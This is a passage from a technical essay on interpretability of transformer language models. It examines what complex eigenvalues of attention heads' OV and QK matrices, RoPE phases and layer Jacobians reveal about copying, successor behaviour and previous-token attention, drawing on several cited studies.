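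Even with a better control, this plot can't test for rotation in the stream, because its second axis is computed from the first. The rate of change of a sine wave is always a quarter-cycle ahead of the wave. A rotation of the stream needs two different directions in its 4,096-dimensional space, with one a quarter-cycle behind the other, and this plot shows only one direction against its own rate of change. Churchland's plots do have two independent axes, each a different combination of neurons, so their quarter-cycle lag is a finding about the data. For the language model, computing the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian is a more direct test.

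## What do complex eigenvalues say about what an attention head copies?

An attention head allows a more direct test for rotation than recorded activations do. Its main non-linear step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. When Elhage and colleagues hold those weights fixed at their values from an actual run, the head's output is a linear function of the stream vectors it reads. A token with stream vector x and attention weight a contributes a · W_O W_V x to that output. (Models normalise x first, but this step can be merged into W_V, except for a scale factor that varies between tokens.) Computing the eigenvalues of W_O W_V therefore requires neither a fixed point nor a fit to data.

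### Eigenvectors from the small matrix

The recipe given earlier for a head's modes uses the small matrix W_V W_O. To see why it works, suppose that W_V W_O s = λ s, with λ not zero, and multiply both sides on the left by W_O:

W_O W_V (W_O s) = λ (W_O s)

So W_O s is a right eigenvector of the large matrix, with the same eigenvalue. It can't be zero, because W_V maps it to λ s. Similarly, if tᵀ W_V W_O = λ tᵀ, multiplying on the right by W_V gives

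(tᵀ W_V) W_O W_V = λ (tᵀ W_V)

The mode writes along W_O s and reads along tᵀ W_V. The recipe divides the left vector by λ because the product of the two is λ tᵀs. No mode with a non-zero eigenvalue is missing, because if r is such an eigenvector of the large matrix, W_V r is an eigenvector of the small one. For a complex pair, the real and imaginary parts of W_O s span the write plane, and those of W_Vᵀ t span the read plane.

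Swapping the factors preserves the non-zero eigenvalues but can change the singular values. Let W_O be the column (3, 4) and W_V the row (1, 0). Then W_O W_V has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), so its non-zero eigenvalue is 3 and its largest singular value is 5. W_V W_O is the number 3, so its eigenvalue and singular value are both 3. Elhage and colleagues published a correction after their software made this swap while computing a matrix norm. The corrected diagram showed more connections between heads than the original.

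### From tokens to tokens

An eigenvector of W_O W_V is a direction in the stream, which is hard to read by itself. Elhage and colleagues therefore extend the matrix at both ends:

W_U W_O W_V W_E

The embedding W_E turns a token into a stream vector. The unembedding W_U turns a stream vector into logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. The entry in row j and column i is how much full attention to token i directly raises the logit of token j.

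With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Swapping the factors as before gives W_V W_E W_U W_O, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues but is only 64 by 64 in a typical small model. If s and t are now right and left eigenvectors of this smaller matrix, the full matrix has the right eigenvector W_U W_O s, which is a list of logit changes, and the left eigenvector tᵀ W_V W_E, which is a list of weights on the tokens the head might attend to.

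The product W_E W_U can change the eigenvalues completely. For example, a model could have a four-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of two tokens. The embedding puts the tokens on the first two axes, the unembedding reads the last two, and the head moves the first axis to the third and the second to the fourth. Applying W_O W_V twice gives zero, so all its eigenvalues are zero. But the token-to-token matrix is the identity, so both its eigenvalues are 1 and the head copies perfectly. W_O W_V describes what a second copy of the head would do with the first one's output. Only the token-to-token matrix compares the tokens attended to with the tokens promoted.

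Real models fall between this example and one where the two versions agree. Elhage and colleagues found that some dimensions of the stream serve both embeddings and unembeddings, while others serve only one.

Finding that much of a head's output lies outside the embedding's space does not by itself show that this mismatch explains an unfamiliar-looking OV matrix. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer model to continue sequences of vectors that follow the rule aₙ = c aₙ₋₁ + d. Its first layer adds roughly 2.1 to 2.5 times the previous vector to the current one, yet the layer's OV matrices do not look like multiples of the identity. Bhargav and Gu attribute this to output outside the space the embedding uses, which by length is 84% of what the heads write. However, that space has at most 40 of the stream's 128 dimensions,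 so a random vector would have about the same share of its length outside it (√(88/128), or 83%).

### The copying score

If the token-to-token matrix has a positive real eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. The combination usually has both positive and negative entries. It might contrast plural words with singular ones, for instance, so that attending to a plural word promotes plural words and suppresses singular ones. Elhage and colleagues use this idea to detect copying, and summarise a head's eigenvalues in the score

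Σλ / Σ|λ|

The score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this measure, and inspecting their weights gave the same result.

Random matrices usually score close to zero. For an n by n matrix of independent normal entries with variance 1, the numerator has a standard deviation of √n and the denominator is about ⅔ n√n, so the score has a standard deviation of about 1.5/n, or 0.023 for a head of 64 dimensions. Very unequal singular values would increase this standard deviation, because a few eigenvalues would then dominate both sums.

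The sum of the eigenvalues equals the trace, which here is the total effect of all tokens on their own logits. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a high score as copying "on average" and warn that non-orthogonal eigenvectors allow exceptions. Suppose the matrix for two tokens, A and B, has the rows

(4, 3)
(−2, −1)

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the score is a perfect 1. But the head promotes A over B whichever of the two it attends to. Attending to B raises A's logit by 3 and lowers B's by 1.

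The same matrix is a counterexample to an inference in *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023), which concludes that an OV matrix is symmetric and positive definite because its eigenvalues are real and positive. That conclusion follows only if the matrix is also normal.

### What a rotation does to the score

The two eigenvalues in a conjugate pair with modulus m and angle θ sum to 2m cos θ, since their imaginary parts cancel, and their moduli sum to 2m, so the pair by itself would score cos θ. That is 0.5 for a rotation of 60 degrees, 0 for 90 degrees and −0.5 for 120 degrees. The score for a whole head is the average of cos θ over all its eigenvalues, weighted by modulus, with θ equal to 0 for positive eigenvalues and 180 degrees for negative ones.

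A head that promoted the next weekday and did nothing else would have the cyclic shift as its token-to-token matrix. The seven eigenvalues add up to zero, so the score is exactly 0, although the head acts with complete regularity. The trace gives the same answer more directly, because no day raises its own logit. Small additions to the shift move the score a long way in either direction:

| Effect of attending to a weekday | Score |
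|---|---|
| raises the same day | 1 |
| raises the same day and the next equally | 0.78 |
| raises the next day by 2 and the other six by 1 | 0.50 |
| raises the next day | 0 |
| raises the next day and lowers the same day equally | −0.80 |
| lowers the same day | −1 |

The heads in the third and fourth rows make identical predictions. Adding the same number to every logit can change a head's eigenvalues, but it doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax computes from those logits.

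Such an addition can even create a complex pair. For example, a matrix for A and B with rows (2, −5) and (1, −2) has eigenvalues ±i, a quarter-turn, and a score of 0. Attending to A raises A's logit by 1 more than B's, and attending to B lowers B's logit by 3 less than A's, so the head favours whichever token it attends to. Subtracting each column's average removes the rotation without changing the predictions, leaving rows (0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), with eigenvalues 2 and 0 and a score of 1. Anyone interpreting complex pairs in a token-to-token matrix should subtract the column averages first.

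### Successor heads

Some language models contain heads that increment their input. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday" and do the same for months and numbers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives preliminary results on similar heads in an 18-layer model. For about 80% of the tokens tested (numbers, letters, days and months), the best head promoted the successor more than any other token in the test. The second-most promoted token often had the right position in a different list. For example, given "1", the head promoted "2" but also "second" and "February". It almost always suppressed earlier items in the same list. Removing the three heads that scored highest on this test had the largest, third-largest and fifth-largest effects on the model's ability to continue such lists.

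Neither study appears to report the eigenvalues of these heads. Both find the heads by counting correct successors, and Anthropic also looks for patterns that recur across heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) instead searches for them by where they attend, in three models of about a billion parameters. In two of the models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the best candidates give at least 78% of their attention to the current token, as successor heads should. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gives 91% to the previous token and 7% to the current one, so the search may have selected a head that does something else.

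The spectrum would be easy to compute. *Successor Heads* takes each token's vector after the model's first feed-forward block instead of directly from the embedding. That block is non-linear, but its outputs for a fixed list of tokens are a fixed set of vectors. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix E, the token-to-token matrix for the list is W_U W_O W_V E, with W_U restricted to the same tokens. The stream matrix W_O W_V would be less suitable because, according to *Successor Heads*, these heads read from one space and write to another, much like the head in the four-dimensional example.

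The expected angles are less obvious. If a head treats the week as a cycle, the pairs should lie at the angles of the weekday shift, the smallest of which is 51.4 degrees. But *Successor Heads* explains how numbers are incremented by using features shared by numbers with the same last digit, and these features do not account for days. Adding one in a cycle of ten turns the slowest mode by 36 degrees. Feucht and colleagues discuss number features in language models with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which would give turns of 180, 72, 36, 18, 7.2 and 3.6 degrees. With so many candidate angles, a close match to any one of them would be weak evidence.

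Numbers pose a further difficulty because they do not form a cycle. If 1 promotes 2, 2 promotes 3 and so on up to 10, which promotes nothing, every eigenvalue is zero and the score is 0/0. A tiny effect from 10 back to 1 would spread the eigenvalues around a circle, as with the chain of ones discussed earlier. The complex pairs of a number-incrementing head may therefore depend more on such weak effects than on the increments themselves.

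### Negative and complex eigenvalues in other heads

A head with large negative eigenvalues can remove information. If it attends entirely to the current token and has an eigenvalue of −1, adding its output to the stream cancels the matching mode. Elhage and colleagues found heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V that attend mainly to the current token, and suggest that these heads free space in the stream for later layers. In Bhargav and Gu's model, the last layer's heads have strongly negative copying scores, and their OV matrices resemble the negative identity. These heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them, which corrects an overestimate from the first layer.

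Antonym heads, which promote "cold" after "hot" and "false" after "true", also have negative eigenvalues. Such heads appeared in 11 of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters. The one in Pythia 1B gave the right opposite for just over 60% of 108 test words. Its largest eigenvalues are close to −1 with almost no imaginary part, and the antonym heads of the other models show a similar pattern.

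The pattern makes sense because taking the opposite twice returns the original word. The matrix that swaps two words, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), has eigenvalues 1 and −1. It leaves "hot plus cold" unchanged and flips the sign of "hot minus cold". A perfect antonym head therefore needs no complex pair, and its copying score would be 0, the same as a perfect successor head's. The measured eigenvalues suggest that the real heads reverse the difference more strongly than they preserve the sum. An attempt to confirm this by manipulating individual eigenvector directions gave no clear result.

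The clearest claim that a head's OV matrix rotates something comes from a very small model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies models trained on a symbolic version of a common test, in which a sentence mentions two names and repeats one, and the model has to supply the other ("John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to …"). A one-layer model with two heads, an eight-dimensional residual stream and four dimensions per head solved the task perfectly. The first head's output lies mainly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's lies mainly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, so adding the outputs cancels the incorrect name.

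The first head copies and has positive OV eigenvalues. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. In a head with four dimensions, that means two positive eigenvalues and one conjugate pair. Adhikari interprets the pair as a rotation with inversion, which subtracts from the logit of the other name.

The pair's existence is weak evidence for this, because a random 4 by 4 Gaussian matrix has two real eigenvalues and one complex pair 72% of the time, by the formulas of Edelman and colleagues. The signs are a little more informative. If they were independent, about one in eight of these matrices would have two positive real eigenvalues and a complex pair with a negative real part.

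Suppressing the other names does not require a rotation either. A six-name matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else promotes the attended name and lowers the rest, but it is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are real. A direct test would be to subtract the pair's term, 2 Re(λ r lᵀ), from the head's matrix and rerun the model, which would take almost no time because the task has only 60 possible inputs.

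### What the left eigenvectors would add

A list of eigenvalues does not identify the tokens involved. In the token-to-token matrix, each token i has a complex number lᵢ in the left eigenvector, and each token j has a complex number rⱼ in the right one. Through one conjugate pair, attending to token i changes the logit of token j by

2 Re(λ rⱼ lᵢ) = 2m |rⱼ| |lᵢ| cos(θ + phase of rⱼ + phase of lᵢ)

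when lᵀr = 1. The size of lᵢ determines how strongly token i excites the mode, and the size of rⱼ how strongly the mode can affect token j. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the two phases as well as on θ.

If the matrix is normal, the phases of rᵢ and lᵢ cancel for every token, so a pair at 90 degrees has no effect on any token's own logit. In a non-normal matrix, the phases need not cancel. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −5) and (1, −2) has eigenvalues ±i, but it raises A's own logit by 2 and lowers B's by 2. These effects add up to zero, as they must for a pair at 90 degrees.

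The left and right eigenvectors both matter for real eigenvalues too. In the earlier matrix with a perfect copying score, the mode with eigenvalue 2 has the left eigenvector (1, 1) and the right eigenvector (3, −2). It responds equally to both tokens, and in each case promotes A and suppresses B. Someone who looked only at the right eigenvector would see a self-reinforcing contrast between A and B, and would miss that attending to B also promotes A.

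In a small character-level transformer trained on texts by Nietzsche in 2026, one head had a copying score of 0.615, while none of the other 23 scored above 0.35. The experimenter gave up on reading its eigenvectors because characters with long embedding or unembedding vectors dominated the lists, and there seemed to be no way to correct for this when each eigenvector mixed all the characters. Matched eigenvectors might have helped, because lᵢ depends on the embedding of character i but not its unembedding, and rⱼ depends on the unembedding of character j but not its embedding. Each lᵢ can therefore be divided by the length of the character's embedding, and each rⱼ by the length of its unembedding. The corrected lists are no longer eigenvectors, but they still show which characters excite the mode and which ones it promotes.

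The experimenter instead read individual entries of the token-to-token matrix and found more than copying. Attending to an opening bracket promoted both another opening bracket and a closing one. Promoting a closing bracket is useful, but it contributes nothing to the trace because its entry is off the diagonal. The head did not close brackets properly, because it attended to the most recent bracket whether or not that bracket still needed closing.

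The left eigenvectors may also help explain why the experiment with antonym heads was inconclusive. Its author suspected that these heads map words from the embedding space to the unembedding space, which isolating single eigenvectors does not capture. If so, the reversal's read and write directions differ, and changing the residual stream along the right eigenvector could largely miss the mode. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) accounts for a similar difference when comparing whole heads by separately considering the subspaces their OV matrices read from and write to, weighted by the data.

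For a successor head, the matched vectors would be a stricter test than the angle alone. If a pair at 51.4 degrees really moves each weekday to the next, the seven weekdays should have similar sizes in both vectors. From one day to the next, the phase should step by 51.4 degrees in the left vector and by the same amount in the right vector, but in the opposite direction. A pair that had this angle by chance would be very unlikely to put all seven days in order in both vectors.

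## What do complex eigenvalues say about where an attention head looks?

The OV matrix determines what a head writes once it attends to a token. Which tokens it attends to depends on the QK matrix, M = W_Qᵀ W_K. For a token with stream vector x that is looking for information (the query) and a token with vector y that may supply it (the key), the head computes the score

xᵀ M y = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

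Most of M's non-zero eigenvalues can be complex, but the model uses M to compute a number, not a vector that it could multiply by M again. Calling a complex pair of M a rotation therefore requires a different justification from the one that works for OV matrices.

### A matrix of scores is not a map

A matrix used in this way defines a bilinear form, and changing coordinates affects it differently from a map. If the old coordinates x and new coordinates x′ satisfy x = S x′, a map A becomes S⁻¹ A S, which has the same eigenvalues as A. The matrix M of a bilinear form must become Sᵀ M S to keep every score the same, and this usually changes its eigenvalues.

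For example, if M has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), its eigenvalues are 1 ± i, with an angle of 45 degrees. If we measure the second coordinate in units three times as large, the same scores come from the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (3, 9), which has real eigenvalues of about 7.65 and 2.35. The head would still attend to the same tokens, even though the complex pair is gone.

The two rules agree when S is orthogonal, because then S⁻¹ = Sᵀ. Rotating or reflecting the axes therefore leaves the eigenvalues of M unchanged, but stretching the axes can change them. One reason to rule out stretches in a transformer is that the normalisation step before each head rescales stream vectors according to their length, which stretching would change. So the eigenvalues of M are well defined, but they still need an interpretation.

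The angle of a pair does have one. Suppose that, within some plane, M is a rotation by θ times a factor m, and that the query and key lie in that plane at angles φ_x and φ_y. Then

score = m |x| |y| cos(φ_y + θ − φ_x)

which is highest when the key lies θ behind the query. The angle is an offset between a query and the key that suits it best. If the seven weekdays lie in order around a circle and θ is 51.4 degrees, the query "Tuesday" gives its highest score to "Monday", a lower one to itself and a negative one to "Wednesday".

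In a non-normal M, a pair contributes 2 Re(λ (rᵀx)(lᵀy)) to the score. The query acts through the right eigenvector and the key through the left one, so the head can compare the query's content in one plane with the key's content in another. Adhikari describes a QK pair at 2.3 ± 1.6i, in the small model that picks the right name, as amplification with some rotation. The pair's angle is 35 degrees, so if M is close to normal, it favours keys 35 degrees behind the query in the pair's plane, but it does not amplify or rotate anything in the residual stream.

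The softmax adds another ambiguity, as it did for the token-to-token matrix of the OV circuit. Bento (2026) points out in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* that adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. If all token vectors share a component, a change to M can shift the scores in this way, altering the eigenvalues but not the attention weights.

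### Most heads are more symmetric than chance

Starting with the symmetric part S and the antisymmetric part K of M is safer. (From here on, S no longer means a change of coordinates.) Swapping the query and key tokens leaves the score from S unchanged and reverses the sign of the score from K, so K gives any vector a score of zero with itself. K therefore measures how much more one token attends to another than the reverse. As shown earlier, a large K does not guarantee complex eigenvalues.

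O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, computed both parts for 9,512 heads in 14 language models and measured the symmetric part's share of the sum of squared entries, ‖S‖²/‖M‖². This share averages ½ + 1/(2N), barely more than a half, for random Gaussian query and key matrices and a stream of N dimensions. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of the heads were above this value, and some were almost entirely symmetric. These percentages don't measure how far above it the heads were. In a model of GPT-2's size, random heads would stay within a few thousandths of a half, so a head at 0.51 would stand out.

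One striking regularity in these heads has nothing to do with training. In every head, S had exactly as many negative as positive eigenvalues, one of each for every dimension of the head. The reason is the identity

a · b = (|a + b|² − |a − b|²) / 4

O'Desky sets a = W_Q x and b = W_K x and writes a token's score on itself as a sum of n positive squares and n negative ones, where n is the head's dimension. By a theorem of Sylvester, no invertible change of coordinates, even a stretch, alters these counts. An earlier study had counted 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest of one GPT-2 head and suggested that they made the head suppress itself. O'Desky shows that the head has 64 eigenvalues of each sign, like every other head of that size whose query and key matrices are not degenerate.

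Training does affect the balance between S and K. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) shows that when a query x attends to a key y, the gradient adds a multiple of x yᵀ to M. Models such as BERT learn to fill in missing words from both sides, so each pair of tokens contributes both x yᵀ and y xᵀ with similar weights, and M becomes more symmetric. In a model that predicts the next word, the later token is always the query, and such models were less symmetric in the paper's survey. But this does not explain why next-word models are still more symmetric than chance, which O'Desky lists as an open question. Part of the answer may be that W_Q and W_K read the same high-variance directions.

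*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) splits each head's table of scores, instead of its weights, into an antisymmetric part ("routing") and a symmetric part ("filtering"). The study ran six short texts through five models with 1,776 heads in total. The symmetric part was usually larger. The antisymmetric part exceeded it in only 48 of 720 heads in GPT-2 Large and 17 of 384 in Pythia-410m. The median size of the antisymmetric part was about 0.7 times that of the symmetric part in BERT and 0.39 times in Pythia.

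They also removed each part from every head of GPT-2 Large. Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, rose from 14 to 985 without the antisymmetric part and to 12,034 without the symmetric part. These are loss increases of 4.2 and 6.7. Both edits left the model useless, so a gentler edit is more informative. Cutting the antisymmetric part to rank 8 raised perplexity only to 18, while cutting the symmetric part to rank 8 raised it to 88.

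The softmax and the causal mask make these results hard to interpret. Adding a constant to all the scores enlarges the symmetric part without changing the softmax's output. GPT-2's causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so for any two tokens the model uses only the later token's score on the earlier one. Removing the antisymmetric part averages that score with the reverse score, which the model never uses.

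Jamil and Kapadia call all 1,776 heads "dynamically unstable" because each score matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. This does not matter here, because the model does not apply the matrix repeatedly. Almost every large random matrix also has such an eigenvalue.

### Rotary position embedding

Many language models build a rotation into the attention score. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE, to make the score depend on how far apart two tokens are. After a head computes a query or key vector, RoPE groups the vector's entries into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair rotates by 1 radian (57.3 degrees) per token, and each later pair rotates more slowly, down to about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. In a head with 64 dimensions, the second pair rotates by 0.75 radians per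 token.

To see the effect on the score, write one pair of query entries as a complex number q and the matching pair of key entries as k. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, RoPE multiplies them by e^(imθ) and e^(inθ). Their dot product is the real part of one number times the conjugate of the other, so the pair contributes

Re(q k̄ e^(iDθ)), with D = m − n

to the score. The positions matter only through D, the distance back from the query to the key. Now write q k̄ = a + ib. The contribution becomes

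a cos Dθ − b sin Dθ

For a key the same distance ahead, D changes sign, which leaves the cosine term unchanged and flips the sign of the sine term. The earlier key's score minus the later key's is −2b sin Dθ. The head therefore scores the earlier key higher if b is negative and Dθ is less than half a turn, and it scores the two keys equally if b is zero.

With a causal mask the head never sees later tokens anyway, but b still matters because it can move the peak away from the current token. Let the key be 1 radian ahead of the query in the fastest pair, so that a = 0.54 and b = −0.84:

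| Distance back | Fastest pair, a = 1 and b = 0 | Fastest pair, b set for the previous token | The same with the second pair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1.27 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The rotation from a single eigenvalue pair nearly repeats after six tokens, so a token seven positions back scores nearly as high as the previous token. Adding a pair with a second frequency distinguishes the two positions.

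Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found heads of this kind in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Most of its heads put little weight on the fast pairs, but two in the first layer stood out for using them. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous one. The paper proves that a head with RoPE can make the previous-token pattern arbitrarily sharp if its query equals the key rotated back by one step. It also proves that a head without position information cannot produce this pattern, because it cannot distinguish repeated tokens. The slow pairs hardly change over short distances, so they suit heads that match content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reports the same division between high and low frequencies.

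### The phase and the eigenvalues are different things

RoPE gives a head a different bilinear form for each distance, and M is only the form for distance zero. For pair t, the product q k̄ equals xᵀ M_t y, where M_t is a complex matrix built from two rows of W_Q and two rows of W_K. The sine terms vanish at distance zero, so M is the sum of the real parts of the M_t, plus a term for any dimensions that RoPE does not rotate. The imaginary parts, which distinguish earlier positions from later ones, do not appear in M.

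A head can attend to the previous token even when M has no complex eigenvalues. Suppose that one component is the same in all token vectors, and that W_K reads only this component. Every token then has the same key, k. If every query is k rotated back by one position, the head attends to the previous token whatever the text. M is then a multiple of e eᵀ, where e is the direction of the shared component. This matrix is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are real.

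If W_K has orthonormal rows and reads many directions, and each token's query is its own key rotated back by one step, the head looks one step back for a token similar to the current one. Its matrix is M = W_Kᵀ R W_K, where R rotates each coordinate pair by that pair's RoPE angle θ, and the non-zero eigenvalues of M are e^(±iθ) for those angles. A RoPE head's positional behaviour can therefore give it a complex spectrum, but a head can also have this behaviour without a complex spectrum.

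### Previous-token heads in seven models

Li tested the connection in trained models using the imaginary share of the spectrum (the sum of |Im λ| divided by the sum of |λ|), described in the section on chance. The test focused on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads use the output of these heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

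The seven models handle position in three ways. Some add a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. The others use RoPE, which is applied to a quarter of each head's dimensions in Pythia and to all of them in Llama. In each model, Li took the five strongest previous-token heads and ranked them by imaginary share among all the model's heads.

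| Model | How position enters | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE, 25% | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE, 25% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE, 100% | 0.79 |

Every RoPE model ranks above every model without RoPE. The separation also holds for the strongest head alone and for the top three or ten heads. Head size does not explain the separation, because GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have heads of 64 dimensions. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so the probability of a complete separation by chance is 1/35, or 0.029, which is the smallest value possible with seven models. Li names this as the main statistical limit, along with having only one ALiBi model and one model family with full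 RoPE.

These previous-token heads have an imaginary share of about 0.61, roughly the chance value for random matrices, while the median over all heads is 0.40 to 0.45. They rank in a high percentile because they have kept the complex spectrum they started with, while most other heads have lost part of theirs. One possible reason is that a head that matches content needs a fairly symmetric M, while a RoPE head can get its direction from the phase, so its M needs to change less. BLOOM fits this explanation less well, because its previous-token heads rank low even though its position method, ALiBi, also keeps position out of M.

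With learned position vectors, M itself has to match each position with the previous one. Li argues that a symmetric M can do this. A symmetric M scores the next position as highly as the previous one, but the causal mask hides the next one.

Li also asked how much of the link between imaginary share and previous-token behaviour comes from RoPE's phase. Controlling for the phase removed 38% to 98% of the part of the link that the antisymmetric share did not explain, depending on the model. But a control that scrambled which dimensions RoPE pairs together, and at which frequency, removed 31% to 38% in Pythia. In Pythia-1.4B, the true pairing did not remove significantly more than the scrambled ones. All these measures come from the same weights, so the overlap is not evidence of a causal path.

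### GPT-2: the antisymmetric part is enough

In GPT-2, which has no RoPE, using the complex spectrum did not reliably improve predictions of a head's tendency to attend to the previous token beyond those based on the antisymmetric share, ‖K‖/‖M‖. The antisymmetric share had a rank correlation of 0.47 with this tendency. After Li controlled for that share, the imaginary share had a correlation of −0.21 (confidence interval −0.51 to 0.08). In OPT and GPT-Neo, the corresponding correlation was positive, but Li attributes it to the many heads that hardly attend to the previous token. The strongest previous-token heads in both models still have low imaginary shares.

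Induction heads were more symmetric than other heads, the opposite of what Li had predicted. This is probably because an induction head matches content rather than looking for a position. An earlier previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into each token's residual stream, and the induction head matches that information with the current token. The weights support this explanation. For each of GPT-2's three standard induction heads, the earlier head whose output best fits its QK matrix is the main previous-token head.

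Bento found something similar in four other RoPE models by measuring how much each head's bilinear form changes with distance. Heads whose form changed less tended to be stronger induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. A form that changes little is not enough to make an induction head, though, because it only limits what the head can do.

Li then removed S or K from one GPT-2 head at a time. The increases in prediction loss, summed over all heads, were 2.60 for removing S and 0.39 for removing K, and removing K from any single head raised the loss by no more than 0.02. But on repeated random sequences, which only induction can predict, removing K from one induction head raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, and removing it from the main previous-token head raised it by about half. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads would depend on K. A head can thus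 be fairly symmetric overall and still depend on its antisymmetric part.

### Removing the phase from a head

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Li deleted the sine terms from each head of the three RoPE models, one head at a time, and measured the loss on repeated random sequences. Without its sine terms, a head gives a key the same score whether the key is before or after the query.

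| Model | Most affected head's rank as a previous-token head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 1st of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1st of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2nd of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The strongest previous-token head in Llama is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to supply the induction heads. Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01 when removed individually. These included other strong previous-token heads, perhaps because several heads perform the same function and the rest compensate when one is removed. Li acknowledges that removing one head at a time cannot test this explanation.

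The experiment shows that these heads need the phase, but not that they need the complex eigenvalues of M. Deleting the imaginary parts more than quadrupled the loss in Pythia-410m, but it left M and all its eigenvalues unchanged, because M is the sum of the real parts.

### The signature during training

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, and Li analysed 22 checkpoints each from the 410m and 160m models. Li measured the phase share, which is the fraction of the squared size of the matrices M_t that comes from their imaginary parts. This fraction is a half at the start of training.

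All heads looked random for the first half-billion tokens of training. Previous-token behaviour then appeared abruptly, with the score of the eventual previous-token head rising from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000 in both models. That head's phase share was in the bottom 4% of heads at step 512 and in the top 10% by step 1,000. The checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether the score or the phase share changed first, but the phase share did not predict which head would take on the role.

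The median imaginary share of the other heads fell later still, from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other. Most of this fall came after the behaviour had formed, and it took about a hundred times as much text. The contrast in the table of seven models is therefore largely due to changes in the other heads after the previous-token heads were working.

### Training with a channel banned

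A head that depends on its phase after training might have been able to learn the task another way. To test this, Li trained small models with two attention layers, four heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. Each sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and the rule held 90% of the time, so a model could predict the next token only by looking up what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Penalties during training pushed either K or the imaginary parts of the M_t almost to zero.

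| Position scheme | Banned | Training steps until induction forms, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | nothing | 1 (600 steps) |
| Learned vectors | antisymmetric part of M | 2.9 |
| RoPE | nothing | 1 (940 steps) |
| RoPE | antisymmetric part of M | 1.7 |
| RoPE | phase | 1.4 |

All the models learned the task, and with five random seeds per row, all three delays were statistically significant. The results contradicted three of Li's four predictions, at least in part. Banning the phase slowed learning less than expected, forcing M to be symmetric did slow the RoPE models, and the largest delay came from forcing symmetry in the models with learned position vectors. Without that constraint, these small models match positions through an antisymmetric M, whereas the previous-token heads of large models with learned position vectors end up fairly symmetric after training on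 about a thousand times as much data. It is unknown whether the delays would be similar at that scale.

Without its phase, a RoPE head has only cosine terms, which take the same value one step back and one step ahead. The mask excludes the step ahead, so the sum of cosines only has to be larger at distance one than at distance zero. Every cosine is largest at zero, so some must have negative coefficients. The trained heads had such negative terms, and their scores still peaked at the previous token.

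The RoPE models with a symmetric M kept a phase share of 0.52, and their scores depended on distance in the same way as the unrestricted models' scores. Their antisymmetric share was at most 0.005, so their eigenvalues had almost no imaginary part, yet their heads attended to the previous token as reliably as the others.

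## Do transformer layers rotate the residual stream?

In 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts tested for rotation more directly than they had with their phase plots of single coordinates. They computed the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian J, which maps a small change in the layer's input to the resulting change in its output.

They analysed Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which each have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 dimensions. They also analysed OLMo before training and at an intermediate stage. In every layer, about 98% of the eigenvalues were complex. They conclude that trained transformers "route information through coupled rotational modes at every depth".

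### One token and an average

For each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token's residual stream vector before each layer and passed it through a copy of that layer as if it were the only token. With a single token, the softmax weight is always 1, so the QK matrices have no effect. Apart from a normalisation step, the attention part of J is then the sum of the heads' OV matrices. In ordinary text a token also attends to earlier tokens, so this J describes a computation that the model does not perform on these passages.

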